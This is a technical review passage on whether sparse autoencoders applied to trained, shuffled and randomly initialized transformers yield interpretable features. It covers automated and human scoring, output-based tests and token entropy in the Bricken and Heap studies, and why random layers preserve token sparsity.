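The maximum score is 14 because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits to separate, so it gets no point on the fourth item.

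### A higher median for the shuffled network

The features of the shuffled network, which has no learned structure, had a higher median automated activation score than those of the network trained on 100 billion tokens. The trained network's features still scored much higher than its neurons, which was the result the paper set out to show.

The shuffled network's scores fell into two clusters. To separate them, Bricken and colleagues called a feature single-token if the most active token was the same in all twenty examples from its top activation interval. The shuffled network had more single-token features than the trained one, including features for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. These features fired on the same token even where their activation was weakest, whereas a single-token feature in the trained network can respond to other tokens at lower strengths. Because the test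 includes examples from the whole activation range, the shuffled network's single-token features were easier to predict, and they made up the high-scoring cluster.

The other cluster consisted of features that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as LaTeX or computer code. A label like "LaTeX" would identify the right documents but wouldn't predict which tokens in them activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues tried to interpret these features themselves and couldn't make much sense of them. Outside the single-token group, the trained network's features scored higher than the shuffled network's, which had about the same distribution of scores as ordinary neurons. The reversal in the medians is therefore a real example of the mixture effect shown earlier with invented dictionaries.

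The size of the mixture effect probably depends on the size of the dictionary. In the trained network, small dictionaries contained many single-token features. This puzzled Bricken and colleagues, because a network can predict what follows a given token without using its MLP layer. They found an explanation in larger dictionaries, where a feature that had seemed to fire on every word beginning with the token "P" split into many features, each for "P" in a different context. One large dictionary had over a hundred features for "the". A smaller dictionary for the trained network would presumably have contained more single-token features, and its median might have been closer to the shuffled network's.

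Bricken and colleagues ruled out one possible artefact as the cause of the higher median. Claude 2 sometimes failed to mark where its label began, so its full reasoning went to the simulator. This text was longer than a label and could contain more specific clues. The failure occurred for 13% of trained features, 15% of the shuffled network's features and 19% of neurons. Units with long explanations did not score significantly differently from units with short ones.

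### The human ratings

Jermyn rated the trained features highest. In the main comparison, of 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median interval of a trained feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The shuffled network's features again formed two clusters, one at 0 and one above it, but the upper cluster scored lower than the trained features.

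Much of that last difference comes from the rubric. Three of the 14 points depend on the tokens a feature promotes, and Bricken and colleagues say the shuffled network's features scored zero on this part, so they could score at most 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. A feature in the shuffled network that fires only on "file" and gets full marks for everything related to its activations would still score below the trained network's median.

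The human and automated ratings disagree less than they seem to. In both, one group of features in the shuffled network was easy to interpret and another was about as hard as neurons. The easy group might have scored as high as the trained features, or higher, under a rubric that covered only activations. The cluster at 0 is stronger evidence for the trained network, because a feature that suggests no hypothesis would score low under either rubric.

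The blinding may also have been weaker than it sounds. Jermyn had to look at the promoted tokens to apply the rubric, and a clear feature for "file" that promotes unrelated words is easy to recognize as coming from the shuffled network.

Bricken's thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), lists two further caveats about the ratings. First, most of a feature's activations are weak, and weak activations are harder to interpret, so sampling evenly across the activation range makes a feature look more consistent than its typical activation is. Bricken replies that strong activations account for most of a feature's effect on the output. That defence works for the trained network, where the effects make sense, but helps little for the shuffled one. Second, the researchers sampled features at random rather than by importance, and the most important features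 could be less interpretable than the rest, though inspecting the most active features suggested the opposite.

### Scoring labels by effects on the output

A network's last step turns a list of numbers called logits, one per vocabulary token, into probabilities. Raising a token's logit makes that token more likely to come next. In a one-layer transformer, a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear, so researchers can estimate it directly from the weights:

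$$\ell_i = d_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction among the 512 neurons, and $W_{\text{down}}$ is the matrix the MLP block uses to add its output to the residual stream. The factors $\pi$ and $L$ approximate a normalization step by removing the mean and rescaling, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the unembedding matrix. The entries of $\ell_i$ are the feature's logit weights, and a large positive entry means the feature promotes the corresponding token.

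Bricken and colleagues used these weights for a second automated test. Claude 2 received a feature's label and 100 tokens, and judged whether each token could plausibly come next after the feature fired. Fifty tokens were random, and the other fifty ranked roughly 10th to 60th among the tokens the feature promotes. The test left out the top ten because the explainer had already seen them. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained features, 0.53 for the neurons and 0.5 for the shuffled network's features.

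| Measure | Trained network, features | Trained network, neurons | Shuffled network, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score, median | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
| Activation score without single-token features | Highest | Low | About the same as neurons |
| Human rating out of 14 | Median 12 | Median 0 | One cluster at 0, one higher but below the trained features |
| Accuracy on promoted tokens, median | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

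To see why this test separates the networks when activation scores do not, consider the feature for "file" again. In the shuffled network, "file" has the same embedding vector every time it occurs, and that is enough for a feature to fire on it reliably. Its output effects depend on $W_{\text{down}}$ and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ as well. In the trained network, training adjusted those matrices so that activity caused by "file" would raise the probability of whatever tends to follow "file". Shuffling destroys that connection, and the tokens with the highest logit weights become an arbitrary selection from the vocabulary. If Claude 2 considers a fraction $q$ of arbitrary tokens plausible, it accepts about $q$ of the promoted tokens and $q$ of the random ones. Its expected accuracy is then

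$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$$

whatever the value of $q$, and however accurately the label describes the feature's activations.

Bricken and colleagues say that a score at chance is unsurprising for random weights. The check is still useful, because a score well above 0.5 would have shown that the judge could pick out promoted tokens from some clue unrelated to learning. The neurons' score of 0.53 is more informative, because these neurons belong to the trained network and contribute to its predictions, yet score almost the same as features from the shuffled one. A high output score is evidence that training connected a unit's inputs to its effects, but a low score doesn't show that the network is untrained, since the unit may do several unrelated things.

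The explainer saw the ten tokens that a feature promotes most, so a label could describe those tokens instead of the activations and still predict the next fifty if they were similar. Part of the 0.74 may therefore measure how similar a feature's promoted tokens are to each other. They are similar only because of training, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between networks, but the figure is a poor guide to how well a label based only on activations predicts a feature's effects.

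The second weakness lowers the scores of features with narrow effects. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a feature in each network that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the full stop that comes next. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated, because the full stop was the only token with a high weight in both networks and the other weights were interference. For a feature like this, the tokens ranked 10th to 60th are mostly noise, so even a perfect label would score near 0.5.

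### Changing a feature's activation

Logit weights can also overstate what a feature does. Bricken and colleagues note that the effects could be too small to matter, that the feature could fire only where other features make the promoted tokens very unlikely, or that the approximation of the normalization step could be poor. To check, they changed features' activations and observed the output.

Setting the activation of the Arabic script feature to zero throughout a passage made the network give lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens and a higher one to a full stop. Given the numbers from 1 to 10, the network would normally continue counting, but it produced Arabic text when the feature was held at its maximum observed value. The autoencoder had no information about these effects during training, so the agreement between what activates the feature and what it causes is independent evidence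 that the network uses it.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) later applied the same idea to larger models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They amplified one feature while a model wrote text, did the same with two other features chosen at random, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the first feature's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose the right set 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating examples, and 56.5% of the time with labels based on promoted tokens, which were found by a calculation much like the logit weights. Labels based on activating examples were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining the two kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests.

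The inputs that activate a feature can differ considerably from the words it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score is only 0.6. Judged by activations alone, that feature would seem nearly incoherent, while a feature for "file" in a shuffled network would score close to full marks.

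Output tests need their own controls. If researchers amplify a feature enough, the model will repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and this is easy to describe even if the weights are random. The intervention scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* are therefore comparable only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. A label written from the amplified text would also be a weak test of learning, because it could accurately describe an arbitrary effect. A more demanding test would check whether a label written from the feature's activations predicts the effects of amplifying it, since there is no reason to expect this in a shuffled network.

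*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that features with stronger signals in their activations do not necessarily have larger effects, so a high activation score cannot replace a test of those effects. Some causal tests also fail to detect whether the dictionary has learned anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with random, frozen directions did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones, although the language model itself was trained.

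### The main text and the appendix

In the main text, Bricken and colleagues conclude that training gives the network's activations more structure than the mix of tokens in the text alone could explain. They base this on the features that respond to more than one token, which they could interpret in the trained network but not in the shuffled one. In the appendix, they write that the shuffled network's many single-token features fit the hypothesis that dictionary learning finds features of the dataset rather than of the transformer's representations.

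The two statements are compatible if each applies to a different part of the dictionary. An autoencoder can recover regularities of the text from any network that preserves them, and can also recover contextual features that exist only because of training. But the main text omits that the automated scores had a higher median for the shuffled network, so someone who read only the main text would assume that the scores supported the conclusion. Bricken's thesis repeats the passage and also omits this result.

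The overall activation scores are this study's closest equivalent to the fuzzing scores that Heap and colleagues later used on larger models. The random network scored higher than the trained one on this measure, which makes the 2023 study an early and more extreme example of the problem Heap and colleagues reported.

The evidence comes from one small model and one shuffle of its weights. A different shuffle would probably produce the same two clusters, because every shuffled network gives each token a consistent vector. But the proportions could change, and the medians depend on them. The human ratings came from one person, who was also an author of the paper. Single-token features are also easy to find in a one-layer network, since the MLP layer receives each token's embedding after only one attention block has added to it. In a deeper network, later layers receive the combined output of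 many blocks, and random weights might blur the tokens together or keep them distinct.

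## Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson, Lucy Farnik and Laurence Aitchison, at the University of Bristol, extended the comparison to deeper networks. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest has 32 layers, so dozens of blocks of random weights contribute to the vectors its later autoencoders take as input. The researchers posted a first version of the paper in January 2025 and published the final one in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

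In most of these settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. But Heap and colleagues showed that the features differed just by measuring how many different tokens activate each one.

### What the fresh-vector control breaks

Each model came in five versions: the trained model, the model at step 0 of training, two resampled networks (one with trained embeddings and one with random ones), and the control, which receives a new vector of Gaussian noise every time a token occurs.

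In the control, the layers receive a sequence of unrelated noise vectors, so the words of the text cannot affect the activations. Two occurrences of "file" have no more in common than "file" and "drawer". Each feature of an autoencoder trained on these activations still fires most strongly on certain passages, but the tokens in them are arbitrary. The explainer still has to produce a label, which is usually about function words, punctuation and nouns.

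The judge receives only the label and the text, and for this network the text contains no information about where a feature fires. The judge's scores therefore have the same distribution for correctly and incorrectly marked passages, so the expected AUROC is 0.5.

A score well above 0.5 would have revealed a flaw in the pipeline, such as markers that tend to fall on different kinds of words in the two classes. Heap and colleagues published individual scores for 16 randomly chosen control features from Pythia-6.9B. The scores average 0.49 and range from 0.39 to 0.57.

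The control doesn't remove all information about the text, because a token's position still affects the activations. For three of the 16 control features, all five printed excerpts come from the very beginning of a text, which suggests that these features respond to position. Their labels describe parts of speech instead and score 0.39, 0.44 and 0.51. A label such as "the first few words of a text" might have scored above chance.

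Heap and colleagues emphasize that the random networks score much closer to the trained network than to the control. This is a modest claim because the control is at the bottom of the scale. If the trained network scores 0.85 and the control 0.49, even a random network at 0.70 would be closer to the trained one. The random networks' scores are also close to the trained network's in absolute terms, which is stronger evidence.

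### Autoencoders, explainer and judge

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. They used TopK autoencoders with 32 active features and an expansion factor of 64, or 64 features per residual stream dimension. Each autoencoder therefore has 32,768 features for the smallest model, which has 512 dimensions, and 262,144 for the largest, which has 4,096.

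Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public text collection. With 32 features active per token, a feature in the largest dictionary fires about 12,000 times on average during training. Bricken and colleagues had used 8 billion activation vectors for smaller dictionaries, so these autoencoders may have been undertrained. Undertraining would probably harm the trained network's dictionary more than the untrained network's, since a feature for an unusual context gets fewer examples than a feature for a common word.

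Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features at random from each autoencoder and labeled them with a pipeline based on EleutherAI's. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was both explainer and judge. The main metric was the fuzzing score, expressed as an AUROC.

Heap and colleagues did not run simulation, the original scoring method. They note that fuzzing takes much less compute, and the best evidence that it can stand in for simulation is the correlation of 0.70 that Paulo and colleagues found between the two. That correlation came from features of a trained network and could be different for a random one, although single-token features should score near the maximum with both methods. In the shuffled one-layer transformer, which was scored by simulation, the random network also did at least as well as the trained one.

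One hundred features are enough to detect fairly small differences. The individual scores that Heap and colleagues published for the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The average of 100 such scores has a standard error of about 0.011, so a gap of 0.05 between two networks at the same layer would be clearly detectable.

The absolute values are less informative. In experiments on Pythia-160M and a second model, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*) found that simulation, detection and fuzzing scores depend heavily on choices in the pipeline and don't reflect stable properties of the features. Heap and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using one pipeline for all five versions, but an AUROC of 0.85 from their study still shouldn't be compared with an AUROC from another study.

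### Fuzzing scores by size and depth

The AUROC rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific as dictionaries grow, which makes the judge's task easier. Dooms and Wilhelm offer some support in *Tokenized SAEs* (2025). They fed a model each vocabulary item on its own and recorded which features fired strongly. In larger autoencoders, fewer tokens activated each feature.

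Dictionary size is probably not the whole reason. The dictionary grows eightfold from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, but when Heap and colleagues varied the expansion factor on Pythia-160M alone from 16 to 128, also an eightfold change, the metrics stayed stable.

Scores varied less regularly with depth. In the three smallest models, they fell towards the later layers for both trained and random networks. Pythia-1B showed no overall decline. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network's scores fell in the later layers. For that model, the table shows averages of the published individual scores, which cover two randomly chosen features from each of eight layers.

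| Version of Pythia-6.9B | All 16 features | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Resampled, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Resampled, random embeddings | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The trained and random networks have almost the same overall average, but the trained network scores higher in the earlier half of the layers and lower in the later half. Each half contains only eight features per version, so each average has a standard error of about 0.04 and the individual gaps are uncertain. If the pattern is real, the trained network scores worst in the layers where researchers would expect to find its most abstract features.

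### Reconstruction, and a measure that stops working

Heap and colleagues also compared standard measures of autoencoder quality. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. The cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ measures whether the reconstruction points in the right direction, regardless of its length. On both measures, the random networks were broadly similar to the trained one, while the control was often far lower.

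Heap and colleagues speculate that the control's Gaussian noise is the least structured input possible, because no other distribution with the same mean and variance has higher entropy. A dictionary therefore has no regularities to exploit. The control's reconstruction errors tended to increase with depth, while those of the other versions decreased. Heap and colleagues had instead expected the noise to become less Gaussian, and so easier to reconstruct, as it passed through the layers.

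The step-0 network resembled the trained network less than the resampled networks did, most clearly in the sum of the feature activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues attribute this to weight size, which resampling preserves but which differs in the initial checkpoint. In their examples from Pythia-6.9B, a feature for "tasks" in layer 24 of a resampled network reached an activation of 130, while a feature for "Fest" in layer 16 of the step-0 network reached only 10. The two kinds of network still had similar fuzzing scores, so weight size seems to matter much more for the activations than for the labels.

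Loss recovered is the one standard measure that depends on the network's predictions. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and record how much the network's loss increases. They then replace the activations with zeros and record the increase again. The score is usually

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

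Suppose a trained network has a loss of 2.5, which rises to 2.9 when its activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstructions and to 10.5 when they are replaced with zeros. The autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.4/8 = 95% of the loss. A random network predicts no better than chance, even with its original activations, so the same three losses might be 10.90, 10.93 and 10.88. The formula then gives 1 − 0.03/(−0.02) = 2.5, or 250%, which is meaningless. Heap and colleagues therefore interpret this measure only for trained networks, where their autoencoders performed about as well as others in the literature.

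That result also partly addresses the worry about undertraining, because it suggests that the trained networks' dictionaries were of ordinary quality. As further checks, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, used five random seeds on the smallest model, and tried 16 active features as well as 32 on Pythia-160M. The different versions kept the same order in the tests on Pythia-160M, and Heap and colleagues did not change their conclusion after the other checks. They probably used small models for these repeats to save computing time, since the final experiments took about 435 hours on one graphics processor, including 350 for Pythia-6.9B.

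### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' features were simpler even though their labels scored as well. To test this, they took the excerpts that the explainer had seen for a feature and added up the feature's activation on each vocabulary item. If $A_v$ is the total for token $v$, the token's share is $p_v = A_v / \sum_u A_u$, and the entropy of the shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

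A feature that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, because all of its activation falls on one token. If half of a feature's activation falls on "funeral", a quarter on "burial" and a quarter on "mourning", the entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 ln 4 ≈ 1.04. A feature with 97% of its activation on one token and 1% on each of three others has an entropy of about 0.17, so a few weak responses to other tokens raise the entropy only slightly.

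Heap and colleagues describe this measure in words and do not specify a scale. Five equally active tokens would have an entropy of ln 5 ≈ 1.61, but the published values for control features, which fire on a different token in almost every excerpt, are only around 0.54. Heap and colleagues must have rescaled the values, which are therefore useful for comparing features within the study but not as absolute quantities.

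Among the published features from Pythia-6.9B, entropy rose with depth only in the trained network, where it averaged 0.14 in layers 0 to 12 and 0.52 in layers 16 to 28. The three random networks had averages between 0.07 and 0.16 in both ranges. The control's averages were high in both, at 0.56 and 0.52.

High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the control has it at every depth. A feature that fires on arbitrary tokens and a feature for an abstract idea both activate on many different words. The fuzzing score helps distinguish them because it measures whether anyone can describe what the words have in common. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy and fuzzing score against each other, and found features high in both only in trained networks.

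The individual features from Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern. Of the 16 from the trained network, four have an entropy above 0.4 and an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the 48 from the random networks do. The two of those 48 with the highest entropies, 0.37 and 0.35, have AUROCs of only 0.66 and 0.62. In the control, all 16 features have an entropy above 0.4, and none has an AUROC above 0.57.

This is a better test than either measure alone, but it misses some learned features. A feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" depends on context, yet its entropy is zero because all of its activation falls on one vocabulary item. A layer 8 feature in the trained network may be a real example. It fires on "you" in advice and sales copy, with an entropy of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.96. These numbers alone don't distinguish it from a feature of a random network that fires on every "you".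 Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is not a direct measure of what they call abstractness.

Differences in spelling, by contrast, can raise a feature's entropy without making the feature more abstract. The vocabulary may have separate entries for "Black" and "black", or for a word with and without a space before it, so a feature for a single word can have an entropy above zero.

### Accurate, vague and mistaken labels

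The published examples also include the labels, and many of these are poor. This table lists ten features from Pythia-6.9B, with some labels shortened.

| Version and layer | What the excerpts have in common | Label | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled, trained embeddings, 28 | "&" | The ampersand symbol | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Resampled, random embeddings, 24 | "vegetables" | The word "vegetables" | 0.00 | 0.96 |
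| Resampled, random embeddings, 20 | "circuit" | Technical terms, often for electronic components | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Resampled, trained embeddings, 16 | "blind" | Various nouns of different types | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Resampled, trained embeddings, 12 | "unted", as in "haunted" | The token "ol" | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Trained, 0 | "Kre", as in "Kreikas" | Words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or renewal | 0.01 | 0.96 |
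| Trained, 16 | Numbers in European street addresses | Numbers used as identifiers or reference values | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Trained, 20 | Surnames of actresses, such as Dunham and Jolie | Parts of personal names, specifically surnames | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Trained, 28 | The company name Procter & Gamble | Fragments of words, often function words | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Control, 28 | The first words of a text | Parts of speech, often function words or punctuation | 0.46 | 0.51 |

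The "&" and "vegetables" features score close to 1, as the earlier calculation predicts. The labels for "circuit" and "blind" are needlessly vague, and those features score lower. A better explainer would presumably have named both words, which would have raised the random networks' average.

A better explainer would also raise the trained network's scores, particularly in its later layers. The Procter & Gamble feature is coherent, and anyone could label it correctly from the five excerpts, but the explainer described fragments of words and the feature scored 0.71. This supports the idea that the trained network's scores fall with depth partly because its features become harder to describe, not only because they become less coherent.

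The street-address feature has the opposite problem. It scores 0.96 even though its label would also fit a page number or a phone number. Randomly marked tokens are rarely numbers, so the judge almost never has to distinguish an address from another number. The score therefore doesn't measure how specific the feature is to addresses, which would be the hardest part to reproduce in a random network.

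Some labels score highly even though they are plainly wrong about the printed excerpts. Labels wrongly describe "Kre" as a prefix that indicates renewal and "haunted" as containing "ol". In a resampled network with random embeddings, a feature whose excerpts all show "cou", as in "couple", has a label about polite expressions of gratitude that scores 0.95. Some of these features may also fire on words that match their labels, in passages that the explainer saw but the paper does not print.

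The format of the test could be another cause. In the version that Paulo and colleagues described, the judge evaluates five passages at once. If three of them have "cou" between the markers and two have unrelated words, the judge could pick out the three because they match each other, whatever the label. A feature with varied tokens would offer no such clue. If Heap and colleagues used the same format, it may have raised the scores of single-token features beyond what accurate labels alone would produce. Giving these features wrong labels would test this, because their scores should drop to 0.5 if the format isn't helping. Paulo and colleagues got scores near chance with random labels, but for a trained network's dictionary as a whole, not for its single-token features.

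### The forum reply

Soon after the first version of the paper appeared, a user of an online forum asked in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* whether it should change anyone's opinion of sparse autoencoders. Part of the post's title compares the paper to a study of a dead salmon that cast doubt on much of brain imaging. One person who replied argued that autoencoders on random networks still find single-token features, which are the easiest kind to label, and that all the features sampled for those networks in the paper's appendix were of this kind.

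The appendix supports this. It shows three features from each of the three random versions of Pythia-6.9B, and each feature's strongest excerpts all have the same active token. The nine tokens are "trainers", "papers", "Fest", "lat", "small", "tasks", "Pul", "Stark" and "Christian". One of the three features from the trained network also has only one active token, "Security", in its strongest excerpts.

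Nine features with three excerpts each are a small sample, and a feature's strongest excerpts can make it look more specific to one token than it is. The label for the "trainers" feature also mentions units of measurement and abbreviations, so the explainer's input probably included excerpts where the feature fired on other tokens. The entropy values in the final version are a better check, with 45 of the 48 random-network features below 0.2, compared with six of the 16 from the trained network. The reply's claim that random networks yield mainly token-bound features was therefore correct.

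"Single-token" is slightly too strong. Only six of the 48 have an entropy of 0.001 or less. Many of the others have labels that list unrelated words, such as "audio" and "laid", or "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". These features resemble polysemantic neurons more than clean detectors for one word. They still score 0.98 and 0.92, because labels that are easy to apply do well in fuzzing, and a judge can search for four words almost as easily as for one.

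According to the same reply, a trained network had a feature that responds to a token's position, which a random network would not have. Nobody in the thread tested this. Another contributor blamed the result on the methods for evaluating autoencoders and offered to bet that well-trained features from random networks would be much worse in quality. The entropy analysis in the final version largely supports that prediction, but the fuzzing score's failure to detect the difference is still a problem.

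### Single-token features in trained models

Trained networks also have single-token features, and their share affects the comparison with untrained networks. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 3.5 million features in dictionaries for five trained models, counting a feature as single-token if it fired on one vocabulary item and its variants. These features were concentrated in layer 0 and became much rarer with scale in residual-stream autoencoders. GPT-2 Small showed a sharp change within the first few layers, which the study interprets as the boundary between representing tokens and combining them.

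This agrees with the low entropy that Heap and colleagues found in the early layers of trained networks. It also helps explain why the trained Pythia-6.9B scores well there, since easy features are common in those layers with or without training. In later layers the trained network has other kinds of features, while the random networks' features stay tied to individual tokens.

The study also found that, at a similar scale, single-token features in layer 0 were about 46 times as common for GemmaScope (autoencoders for Google's Gemma models) as for LlamaScope (autoencoders for Meta's Llama models). GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, in which each feature has a learned threshold, and LlamaScope uses TopK. The underlying models also differ, so the type of autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. But Heap and colleagues used only TopK autoencoders in their main experiments, and another type might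 have given the same trained network a different share of easy features and a different average score.

Explainers also write vague labels for single-token features in trained networks. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features with their labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. The label contained the feature's top token for only 64% of single-token features, the easiest kind to label, and for 8% of features the study classed as polysemantic.

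The study identified single-token features from their activations, then checked the result using the features' directions in the dictionary. The direction of a single-token feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the embedding of its top token, compared with 0.39 for the other features. The similarity decreased in later layers. For 89% of single-token features, the same token was also the closest match in the unembedding matrix, compared with 12% of the others. In GPT-2 Small, one of the models in the study, the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same, so the unembedding result partly follows from the embedding result. In a network where the two matrices are random and independent, there would be no reason to expect the unembedding match.

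### From the first version to the final one

The first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, described the features of random and trained transformers in its abstract as "similarly interpretable" across all the model sizes and layers tested. This version already included the entropy measurements, but its title and abstract did not reflect the difference those measurements showed.

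In the final version, Heap and colleagues changed the title to make the metrics its subject and limited the claim of similar scores to "many settings". They conclude in the abstract that high average scores do not by themselves guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered features the network learned and uses. They call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend that researchers routinely include randomized networks for comparison and develop measures of abstractness.

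The new wording fits the evidence better because the experiments compared scores, and two dictionaries can have the same average score even if one contains mostly features for "vegetables" and "&" and the other contains features for street addresses and the surnames of actresses. The first version also used toy models to explore why random networks yield sparse features, but did not establish which of its two explanations applies to language models.

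## Why an untrained network yields features that can be labelled

The random one-layer transformer and the random Pythia models both yielded features for single words. This has four possible causes. First, text may already be sparse, and random layers may preserve that sparsity. Second, random layers may make their input sparser. Third, the autoencoder learns from real text even when the network has learned nothing. Fourth, the explainer has already been trained on language. Heap and colleagues proposed the first two explanations and explored them with small synthetic datasets.

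### Sparse text passes through random layers

The input to a language model is extremely sparse, because exactly one token from the vocabulary occurs at each position. Let $z$ be a vector with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The network receives $x = Dz$, where the columns of the matrix $D$ are the embedding vectors. The vocabulary has far more tokens than $x$ has dimensions, so the tokens are in superposition before the first layer, whether the embeddings are trained or random.

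In a random embedding table, the vectors for different tokens are nearly orthogonal. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, notes that cosine similarities between random vectors scale as one over the square root of the dimension. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token's nearest neighbour would still have a similarity of only about 0.07.

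Heap and colleagues considered a more general case, with several active features and some Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ whose covariance is $\Sigma$. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon, \qquad W\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, W\Sigma W^{\top})$$

The result has the same form as the input. The sparse list $z$ hasn't changed, and only the feature directions and the shape of the noise are different. For example, take three features in two dimensions:

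$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad WD = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Active feature and strength | $z$ | $x = Dz$ | $Wx$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "file", 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| "span", 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| "vegetables", 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (3, 3) | (9, 0) |

The multiplication moves every occurrence of "vegetables" from the direction (1, 1) to the direction (3, 0), which an autoencoder can use just as well. If the noise had variance 0.01 in both dimensions, its variances would become 0.05 and 0.02, with a covariance of 0.01.

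The matrix also preserves ambiguities. If "file" and "span" are both active with strength 1, then $x$ = (1, 1), the same as when "vegetables" alone is active with strength 1. The matrix maps both cases to (3, 0). An autoencoder trained to keep few features active will use "vegetables" either way.

Some matrices destroy information. If all four entries of $W$ were 1, "file" and "span" would end up in the same direction. But a square matrix of random Gaussian values has zero probability of merging two directions exactly, though it may bring them close enough that noise makes them hard to tell apart.

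This derivation doesn't cover the nonlinear functions in real layers. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, analysed layers that multiply their input by a random Gaussian matrix and apply a ReLU. They showed that such layers roughly preserve the geometry of the data, including data in which each input combines a few dictionary elements. They also concluded that random layers pull similar inputs together more than dissimilar ones, which would help to sort data into classes. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, traced that conclusion to a term with the wrong sign. In the corrected version, a layer shrinks squared distances to between a quarter and a half of their original size, and distances between similar inputs shrink less. A random layer therefore keeps inputs distinct without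 grouping them into categories, which fits the finding that features of random networks respond to particular tokens rather than abstract ideas.

Many such layers in a row would still cause trouble. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, the expected cosine after one layer is approximately

$$\cos\theta' = \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{\pi}(\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta)$$

Two token vectors that start at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one layer. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.87 after ten layers, when most of each vector is a component that all tokens share.

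Transformers slow this down because each block adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If an MLP block's output has the same length as its input and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the two tokens is 0.16 after one block, instead of 0.32.

Attention can also make tokens more alike. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated how similar the tokens of a passage become as they pass through a random transformer, and checked the results on a version of BERT, an early transformer model. When the attention weights are small, each position attends almost equally to the whole passage, so the attention output is nearly the same at every position. When the weights are large, attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens. Small weights combined with strong skip connections (the paths that carry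 a block's input past it) keep tokens distinguishable, and deeper networks need stronger skip connections.

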